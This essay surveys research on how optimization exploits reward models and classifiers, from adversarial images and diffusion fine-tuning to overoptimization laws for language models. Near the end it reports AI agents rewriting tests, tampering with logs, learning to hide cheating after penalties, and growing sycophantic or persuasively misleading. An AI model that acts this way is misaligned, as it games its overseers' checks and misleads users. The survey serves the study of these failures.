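Ordinary training checks a classifier's answers only at the training images, so it does little to constrain how the score changes between them. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which also trains a robust classifier for guidance, cites a 2021 result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its accuracy. Adversarial training follows the gradient to a new input and checks the classifier's answer there, so a misleading gradient is more likely to cause an error.

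The connection between robustness and aligned gradients seems to run both ways. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, and the classifiers became considerably more robust. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), however, alignment peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, and excessively robust models lost both alignment and accuracy.

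*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that try to reconstruct a person's face from a trained model. With adversarially trained models, the gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face throughout the attack. The paper warns that an attack can still fail with gradients like these. It also explains that a generator helps by limiting the search to changes the generator can produce, which filters out the parts of the gradient that lead away from realistic faces.

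Inputs that fool a scorer resembling human perception may also fool people. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs to fool robust classifiers, then showed them to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations had a length of at most 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. These alterations changed what people reported seeing, but random ones of the same size had no effect. If robust reward models behave similarly, their remaining exploits may be responses that also mislead human raters, so collecting more ratings would do less to correct them.

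### A prior that made fooling easier

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a search that changed the weights of small networks instead of pixels. Each network took a pixel's position and returned its color. Because the networks combined functions such as sine waves and bell curves, they tended to draw symmetric or repeating patterns. The search used only AlexNet's scores:

1. Pick a network from the current collection and change it at random.
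2. Draw its picture and get AlexNet's confidence for all 1,000 classes.
3. Wherever the picture beats the best so far for a class, make it that class's new champion.
4. Repeat.

After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 88.11%, similar to that for real photographs. Many pictures scored above 99%, but people who didn't know the intended class would not have recognized them. A search over pixels, also using only scores, reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations. So the preference for regular patterns made the search better at fooling AlexNet, much as using squares helped Square Attack.

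The drawing networks could produce recognizable objects. On the website Picbreeder, where people choose which pictures to breed from, the same kind of network had drawn things that AlexNet often labeled sensibly. Here the search selected pictures by AlexNet's score instead, which rewarded anything that set a class apart, so the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball. Many pictures repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly.

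This early method resembles policy training because it used only scores to search over the weights of a network that produces inputs. Unlike in policy training, each network drew only one picture and had never learned from photographs. The work shows that a prior must favor good outputs, not just be able to produce them.

When the score was the average confidence of three classifiers, the search still found images that scored above 90% for 231 classes. Retraining with the fooling images as a separate class didn't help on handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures in the "fooling" class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing style. A reward model corrected in this way might learn to penalize a style of writing along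 with the exploit.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected the underlying problem was that a classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a class given a picture, but not p(x), how plausible the picture is. A system could use a model of p(x) to discount confident answers about implausible pictures.

### Plausible inputs that the scorer gets wrong

Even a perfect model of p(x) would leave some errors in place. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed picture whose most probable class, under the true distribution of the data, is still y, but which the classifier f labels as something else. To find them, they used an encoder that turns a picture into a short code z, and a decoder that turns codes back into pictures of the same class. They then searched over codes:

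$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The results were changes a person might make, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The learned decoders were imperfect, particularly for photographs of faces, where most results were not very realistic. But Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold examples in artificial images of letters, for which they knew the exact generating process.

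They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, ordinary test errors fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded almost as often as before. They concluded that on-manifold examples are generalization errors. More data of the usual kind should therefore reduce them, but won't do much about off-manifold exploits.

Reznik and colleagues used the image generator BigGAN as a prior in a search for pictures that classifiers misjudge. The search adjusted 130 numbers that controlled BigGAN, using only scores and at most about 11,000 pictures per run. All the resulting pictures contained object-like shapes, though some were ambiguous. The classifiers matched people's answers only about half the time on pictures designed to make them disagree with each other, but 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at other classifiers. The search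 had therefore found weaknesses specific to the classifiers it targeted.

A prior helps with implausible inputs that score highly, but not with plausible inputs that the scorer gets wrong. Suppose a generator draws nonsense once in 10⁴⁰ pictures, and the classifier gives nonsense a score of 1 and good pictures 0.1. At s = 10, guidance makes nonsense 10¹⁰ times as likely relative to good pictures, which is still only about one in 10³⁰. At s = 40, nonsense and good pictures are equally likely. Suppose instead that a good picture and a misleading one are equally plausible, with scores of 0.9 and 0.99. The prior cancels out, and the misleading picture is 1.1 times as likely as the good one at s = 1 and 2.6 times as likely at s = 10.

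For a language model, the equivalent of the misleading picture is a fluent, confident, wrong answer. The prior may even assign higher probability to such answers if they resemble common misconceptions.

### Building plausibility into the scorer

Instead of restricting the search, developers can try to make the scorer recognize implausible inputs. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained image models in which one network supplies both parts of

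$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

They varied how much the training emphasized each part, and compared the models with human vision on six tests, including judgments of gloss and reliance on shape over texture. The models closest to people were always trained on a mixture, often of about equal parts. None of the tests involved searching for pictures with a high class score, so whether such models are harder to exploit remains open.

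Adversarial training alone falls well short of this. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) looked for large, visible changes that make an object hard for people to recognize but leave the classifier's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 100% while that of a separate network standing in for human viewers fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people also found a gap. Adversarial training didn't make the attack less successful. Salvatore and colleagues found that the pictures the most robust networks confidently assigned to a class varied in about 250 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures.

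For now, most of the protection against nonsense has to come from the generator. Guidance keeps the generator's weights fixed, so its prior over plausible pictures stays the same however strong the classifier's influence is. Training changes those weights and can erode the prior.

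## Training image generators on a reward model's gradient

Since 2023, researchers have trained the weights of image generators to raise the score of a frozen reward model, using that model's gradient. This is nearly the test that a commenter in the faces argument had in mind, in which a generator trains against a discriminator that has stopped learning. It also isolates the effect of searching over weights, because it uses the scorer's gradient just as adversarial input search does, and differs only in that the optimizer can't edit each picture directly.

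The reward models in these experiments learned from human judgments. The LAION aesthetic predictor learned from 176,000 ratings of pictures on a 1-to-10 scale. HPSv2 and PickScore learned from people's choices between two pictures made for the same prompt, so their scores also depend on how well a picture fits its prompt.

### Passing the gradient through the sampler

Most of these experiments use diffusion models with 50 denoising steps. If the sampler adds no noise after the initial noise x_T, the finished picture x₀ depends only on x_T, the prompt c and the weights θ. Training then maximizes

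$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\, r(x_0(x_T, c; \theta),\, c) \,\big]$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for one picture is

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r$$

The factor on the right is the gradient an attacker would use to alter the picture's pixels. The factor on the left describes how each weight affects those pixels. Each update therefore moves the picture in roughly the direction an attacker would, to the extent that the same weights can do this across many prompts and noise samples.

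The same weights act at every denoising step, so an exact gradient has to pass back through all 50 steps. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that a naive implementation would need about a terabyte of GPU memory. They cut this to 15 gigabytes by training about 800,000 added weights instead of the original 800 million (a technique called LoRA) and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

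The main methods differ in how many denoising steps they backpropagate through. ReFL stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump, and backpropagates through that prediction alone. DRaFT (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023) finishes the image and backpropagates through all the steps or only the last K. AlignProp (Prabhudesai and colleagues) picks K at random for each update.

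Backpropagating through fewer denoising steps can raise the reward more. Clark and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion's average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.303 by backpropagating through all 50 steps, but to 0.347 by using only the last. They suspect that gradients grow too large over long chains. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that using only the last step did worse than using a random number of steps, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

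### What long runs produce

When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic predictor, with animal names as prompts, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score doesn't penalize this collapse. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colorful and less photorealistic. A generator trained on several rewards at once sometimes added elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

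AlignProp collapsed faster when it always used the full gradient. Within two passes through the training prompts, the generator was producing the same picture for every prompt. AlignProp introduced the random K to prevent this.

Clark and colleagues also tried to stop the collapse by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training. The collapse still happened when they switched off 95% of them, which suggests that the exploit didn't depend on a few of the predictor's units. Adding a reward for variety produced overly stylized pictures instead. Shrinking the added weights after training, which moves the generator partway back to its original state, worked better against overfitting to HPSv2 than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

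### Training on scores alone

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models without using the reward's gradient. Their method, DDPO, applies the policy gradient to the denoising steps, so one score for the finished picture reinforces every step, just as one score for a language model's response reinforces every token.

Training on the reward model's gradient is much faster than reinforcement learning that doesn't use it. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a given HPSv2 score in 48 minutes with AlignProp, which uses the gradient, and in about 23 hours with DDPO, which doesn't. For animals not used in training, the average aesthetic score was 8.7 with AlignProp, 6.8 with DDPO and 5.6 with the original model. In a separate comparison with HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred the quality of AlignProp's pictures to DDPO's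 82% of the time. So using the gradient doesn't in itself make pictures worse, at least if training stops in time.

In DDPO's best-known exploit, a vision-language model called LLaVA described each picture, and a program scored how well the description matched the prompt. On prompts for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

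The trick is obvious to people, but it exploits the fact that writing in a picture often describes what the picture shows. It was probably also easy to find. Image generators of that period often produced garbled lettering, so training may only have had to reinforce lettering that happened to resemble the right number.

Another result from Black and colleagues suggests that training can also produce behavior that a prompt never elicited before training. The original model never drew "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed. The model improved on this prompt because it learned from prompts with other animals and activities. An exploit could spread the same way, from prompts where it already occurs to prompts where it never has. Estimates based on how often each prompt produces an exploit before training would miss this spread.

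*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studies score-only training on Janus-Pro-1B, which generates images token by token instead of by denoising. Training on the HPS preference score produced oversaturated colors, while training with an object detector as the reward produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward tested also led to structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

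They describe these faults as reward hacking, but some may appear simply because HPS hardly penalizes them. In 202 pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without, HPS scored the clean picture higher only 53% of the time. A reward that hardly changes when a picture has extra limbs does little to push the generator toward or away from them. This resembles Russell's point about unconstrained variables, although here they drift instead of going to extremes. Training on HPS also raised the model's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45.

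Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that gradient-based training is more prone to reward hacking because it uses the reward's gradient directly. A fair test would compare images from gradient-based training and other methods at the same reward, because after equal training time the gradient-based run would have optimized much further.

### Searching over the starting noise

Another option is to leave the weights alone and adjust the starting noise ε separately for each picture:

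$$\varepsilon^{*} = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \; r\big(G_\theta(\varepsilon, c),\, c\big)$$

This is an input search in which the generator G acts as the prior. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues made this search practical in *ReNO* (2024) by using generators that need only one denoising step. Their search takes up to 50 gradient steps and 20 to 50 seconds per picture.

They take several precautions against exploits. The search combines several reward models, stops early and rewards noise of a typical length by adding

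$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

where d is the number of values in the noise. This term is highest when the length is √(d − 1). For 16,384 values that is about 128, and random noise almost always has a length close to it. Eyring and colleagues explicitly don't want the highest-scoring noise, because they expect it to produce adversarial pictures.

One demonstration rewarded a single color and penalized the other two. The highest-scoring picture would have been a solid block of that color. The search instead recolored the car and then began to change the background, so the generator kept the result fairly sensible.

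Longer searches can get past this protection. In one example from *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), every sample had left the range of the original model's outputs after 1,000 gradient steps. The paper attributes this to unusual noise, such as a vector of all zeros, on which the generator is inaccurate because similar noise was rare in its training. *MIRA* (2025) reports that noise searches often produce high-contrast, oversaturated or unnatural pictures. It also argues that keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't guarantee that the picture stays close to what the generator would normally produce.

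These faults closely resemble those from training the weights, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking in both DRaFT and *ReNO*. This suggests that the generator does much of the filtering, whether the optimizer adjusts the weights or the noise. The main difference is that training can damage the filter. The full-gradient version of AlignProp made the generator ignore its prompts, which a noise search can't do.

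### Reward hacking as an adversarial attack

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward-gradient training exploits reward models in the same way as an adversarial attack, through small changes to pixels that raise the score without improving the picture. If so, the scores of hacked pictures should be fragile. They measure this fragility as sharpness, the most that the reward can fall when the picture changes by a distance of less than ρ:

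$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \Big]$$

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT, higher sharpness went with lower scores from two other reward models, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This is consistent with sharpness causing bad pictures, but doesn't establish it, because many things change together during training.

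Their remedy is to train on the lowest reward near each picture instead of the reward of the picture itself. For small ρ, this flattened reward is approximately

$$\min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \;\approx\; r(x) - \rho\, \|\nabla_x r(x)\|$$

so it penalizes pictures where the reward is steep. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate a picture and compute the reward's gradient with respect to its pixels and with respect to the generator's weights.
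2. Nudge the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
3. Nudge the picture in the same way.
4. Compute the gradient with both nudges in place, and use it to update the original weights.

The method doesn't require retraining the reward model. Kim and Sim added it to four training methods, including DRTune, which backpropagates through a tenth of the denoising steps, and a version of DRaFT that averages several last-step gradients. The table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, with HPSv2.1 as the training reward.

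| Training method | HPSv2.1, ordinary | HPSv2.1, flattened | PickScore, ordinary | PickScore, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Flattening helped in every row, but it isn't clear whether it did so by blocking exploits. Only ordinary AlignProp ended with a lower PickScore than the untrained model, so the other runs had little hacking to prevent, at least by this measure. Flattening also raised the training reward each time. If it mainly removed exploits, the training reward would probably have fallen while the other scores rose. Some of the benefit probably came from better optimization, especially for AlignProp, whose ordinary run barely improved the reward it was trained on.

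PickScore is also a weak check on HPSv2, because both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP and may share its flaws. ImageReward has a different base model, and its score rose from 0.03 to 0.53 when Kim and Sim added flattening to AlignProp. Their ImageReward result for DRTune is less certain, since they report it as 1.452 in one place and 0.903 in two others.

In tests on two larger generators, 17 people preferred pictures from the flattened versions 57% to 65% of the time for visual quality and 57% to 68% for how well they matched the text. Kim and Sim consider this study too small to be conclusive. Flattening didn't reliably keep the generator near its starting point. It lowered the FID between the original and trained models' pictures from 76 to 49 with ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

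Another experiment makes it less likely that pixel-level fragility is the whole problem. With AlignProp, nudging only the images raised HPSv2.1 to 30.98, and nudging only the weights raised it to 31.56. If the exploits were mostly faint pixel noise, nudging the images should have helped more than nudging the weights.

### Noise, style and readable tricks

Clark and colleagues ran the most direct test of which exploits still appear when optimization changes a generator's weights rather than an image's pixels. They trained a generator so that an ordinary image classifier would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. An attacker who could edit the pixels would need to add only faint noise. The trained generator kept the animals' shapes mostly unchanged but gave them catlike textures. This visible exploit works because the classifier relies heavily on texture.

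How DRaFT works may help explain why the exploits are visible. In its one-step version, the gradient passes only through the last denoising step, which mostly affects fine detail, but the updated weights run at every step. Clark and colleagues found that the pictures changed substantially only when the trained weights ran for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps, so an update based on fine detail changes the whole picture by being applied repeatedly. The weights must also work for many prompts and random starting points, which favors a general style over a faint pattern tailored to one picture.

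However, training a generator's weights can produce noise when noise earns a high reward. Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, and the generator eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. Noise is hard to compress, so this was a correct solution, and each addition of texture along the way had raised the reward. Baluja and Fischer's attack networks also learned alterations specific to one classifier, but their training penalized visible changes. Reward training usually has no such penalty, so a generator can raise its score through large changes in style and may not need faint noise.

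The visible changes could also hide faint noise that people inspecting the pictures would miss. One could check for this noise by slightly cropping, rotating or recoloring the pictures and scoring them again, as Crawford and colleagues did with attacks on classifiers. If a trained generator's pictures still scored high, its exploits would probably be patterns that other reward models also score highly.

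## Training language models on a reward model's scores

Clark and colleagues trained image generators on a reward model's gradient, but developers can't easily do the same with language models because the gradient doesn't pass through the choice of a token. They train on the reward model's scores instead. Policies trained this way still overoptimize, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

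### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing how good the responses really are at each stage of training, and asking people is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place:

1. Take the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, and treat its score as the gold reward.
2. Have a language model write pairs of responses, and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
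3. Train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.
4. Optimize against a proxy, and track the gold score.

They made 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and trained without a KL penalty. They scaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

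With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fit best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

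Some invented constants show how the curves behave. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = 2.5. Gold reward therefore peaks at 6.25 nats, 1.25 standard deviations above the start, and falls back to zero at 25 nats. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning slope, α − β − β ln d, reaches zero when ln d = 2, so gold reward peaks at 1.48 when d = 7.39, or 55 nats. Reinforcement learning takes about 14 nats to reach a gold reward of 1.25, which best-of-n reaches at 6.25 nats.

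Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward reached a higher peak, at a larger KL divergence. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy was no better at exploiting the proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. It gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

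The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result may not be much evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

### The most reward for a given KL divergence

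The ideal solution under a KL penalty, which came up in the faces argument, helps explain why reinforcement learning uses so much more KL. For one prompt, training with a penalty of strength β (unrelated to the β in the curves) maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. In these symbols, the solution from the faces argument is

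$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J, most of the terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* maximizes J. No policy with the same KL divergence from π₀ as π\* can earn a higher average reward, because it would then have a higher J.

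If the starting policy's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this optimum raises the average score by σ√(2K) at a KL divergence of K nats from that policy. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a divergence of 5.9 nats and raises the average by 3.24σ, close to the optimum's 3.44σ. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning can therefore improve only slightly on best-of-1,000, and it can easily fall well short of it.

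Each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and many of the resulting changes are unrelated to the score. A policy that drifts from writing "large" to writing "big" increases its KL without raising its score, so a KL of 50 nats after training is little evidence that the policy has found anything rare. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, while for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare amounts of optimization across methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning had a lower gold reward at first and a higher peak.

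When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why gold reward falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

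$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in gold reward, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mostly to responses that have moved outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

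*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and tests a remedy, which is to refit the reward model partway through training. The refit uses no new data, only the original comparisons, with more weight on those that resemble what the policy now writes. The policy then kept improving where ordinary training stalled. Reweighting can help only if the old comparisons contain something like the new responses, so the policy probably hadn't gone far off-manifold when ordinary training stalled.

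Collecting new labels should help more. Suppose developers split training into k rounds, retrain the reward model before each one, and α and β stay the same. Gao and colleagues calculate that gold reward becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

whose peak is k times as high as with one round. That is roughly Greenblatt's view of how labels pay off, but it assumes that the exploits in each round are no harder to correct than those in the last, which Gleave disputed.

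For labels collected in advance, the returns are much worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model with bell-curve rewards, M comparisons and K nats can raise gold reward by at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only 38%. They tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. The tests used best-of-n and direct reweighting of responses, not policy training. The proof also assumes that nobody knows which responses are good when choosing what to compare. Greenblatt's proposal avoids that limit, because people would label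 the responses of a policy that has already improved.

### When a tiny KL divergence buys unlimited reward

All of this assumes that the scores are not heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the heavy-tailed case, where the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The sum Z is then infinite, and the KL penalty stops working.

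For example, suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. If scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 112 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in a thousand responses gains about 1,500 points with a KL of 0.03 nats. With ever higher thresholds and suitably smaller probabilities, the gain grows without limit while the KL shrinks toward zero.

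If the huge scores are errors, earning them doesn't make the responses better. The policy writes as before 99.9% of the time, and when true quality has light tails, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting model must have almost the same average quality. If instead the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

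The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, one response in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, so a training run would never sample one. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds.

They tested whether scores from two reward models had heavy tails. One model had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly like a bell curve for the smaller model and were ambiguous for Starling. Starling's scores also looked like a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which is a more realistic starting policy.

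Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also ran a faster version of GCG against Starling. The best string it found had a probability of about one in 10⁵⁸² under the chat model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by under 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. However, this was one search of 1,000 rounds. Stronger optimization can find much higher-scoring nonsense, such as the gibberish that later outscored GPT-5 on another reward model.

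The light tails should prevent overoptimization if errors are independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues observed it anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent, and that what inflates the score also makes the response worse. For example, padding an answer would raise its score while lowering its quality.

If a future reward did have heavy tails, a different limit would work. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends capping how many times more likely any action can become. With a cap of 1,000, the probability of a response could rise from one in 10¹⁸ to at most one in 10¹⁵, whatever its score. Giving the reward a maximum value would also prevent the problem.

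### Habits that training amplifies

The formula for π\* also predicts which of a model's existing behaviors will become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to agreement with a user's false beliefs. Agreement becomes more common if exp(r/β) is higher on average for responses that agree than for those that don't. When optimization is weak, this means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Suppose 30% of a model's responses agree, and agreeing adds one point to the reward. The ideal policy agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. If the original model never agrees, the ideal policy never does either, whatever the reward. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behavior in every configuration they tried.

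*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The paper lists length, markdown formatting and emojis as other common exploits.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest recent test in *CRITICHACK*, where they trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that uses eight camera frames to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. They compared it with a simulator signal for whether the drawer is really open. They trained the policies in simulation, then also ran them on a physical robot.

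| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised both the success rate and the rate of opening the wrong drawer. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the problem. Robometer's accuracy also looked good, because most of the starting policy's failures barely moved anything and were easy to tell from successes. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall. A behavior only had to score above average to become more common, so training increased wrong-drawer openings even though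 they scored slightly below successes.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training, using only the starting policy's attempts. It was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while in the other two it fell to zero. Gentler optimization only slowed the problem. Scoring each attempt on pictures in which the other objects were back in their starting positions worked, as in the table's last row.

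This is strong evidence that the formula predicts the direction of change under real policy training. The formula can't predict exploits that the starting policy never shows, and Luo and colleagues note that training the whole policy also creates new behavior.

### Exploits without a neural network to fool

Policies also exploit programs that grade code by running tests, even though these programs have no learned scorer and so nothing like an adversarial example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting the tests and tampering with logs among the exploits of AI agents.

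The formula for π\* suggests why this gets worse on hard tasks. An honest solution and a trick that passes the tests both score 1, so both get the same factor exp(r/β), and π\* produces them in the same ratio as the starting model. If the starting model solves a problem honestly 5% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, even perfect training leaves about 17% of the passing answers dishonest. If it solves a harder problem honestly only 0.1% of the time and still cheats 1% of the time, that share rises to about 91%.

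In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that when several actions tie for best, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to another. Xu uses this to explain earlier findings that models cheated under a simple reward, then learned to hide the cheating when developers patched the reward. When open and hidden cheating tie for best, a penalty for detected cheating makes hidden cheating the better option.

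### Mostly readable, sometimes unfamiliar

Nearly all the exploits researchers have described in ordinary training are readable: padding, formatting, apologies, flattery, the bare "Thought Process:" that a judge wrongly accepted, the wrong drawer and the rewritten test. The starting model already did most of these things sometimes. The main exception, which Lambert describes, is the repetition of rare tokens. In one experiment, training also found gibberish that scores extremely well, but every response in that experiment was nonsense from the start.

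Readable text can still be off-manifold for the reward model. A person can easily understand an answer three times as long as any in the comparison data, or one with an apology in every sentence, but the reward model never learned to judge such answers. Much of the fall in gold reward may come from text like this, though the curves can't show how much, because padding and gibberish would both lower the gold score. The sample answers Gao and colleagues print are readable even at best-of-30,000, but best-of-n can only select from what the starting model writes.

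The published cases are also a biased sample, because developers may stop a run that starts producing nonsense without writing it up. They may also miss wrong answers that are persuasive. Xu cites a 2024 study in which RLHF pushed models from truthful answers toward misleading ones that people found convincing. Developers have the most reason to avoid long runs with no KL penalty, which are the most likely to produce text unlike ordinary language.

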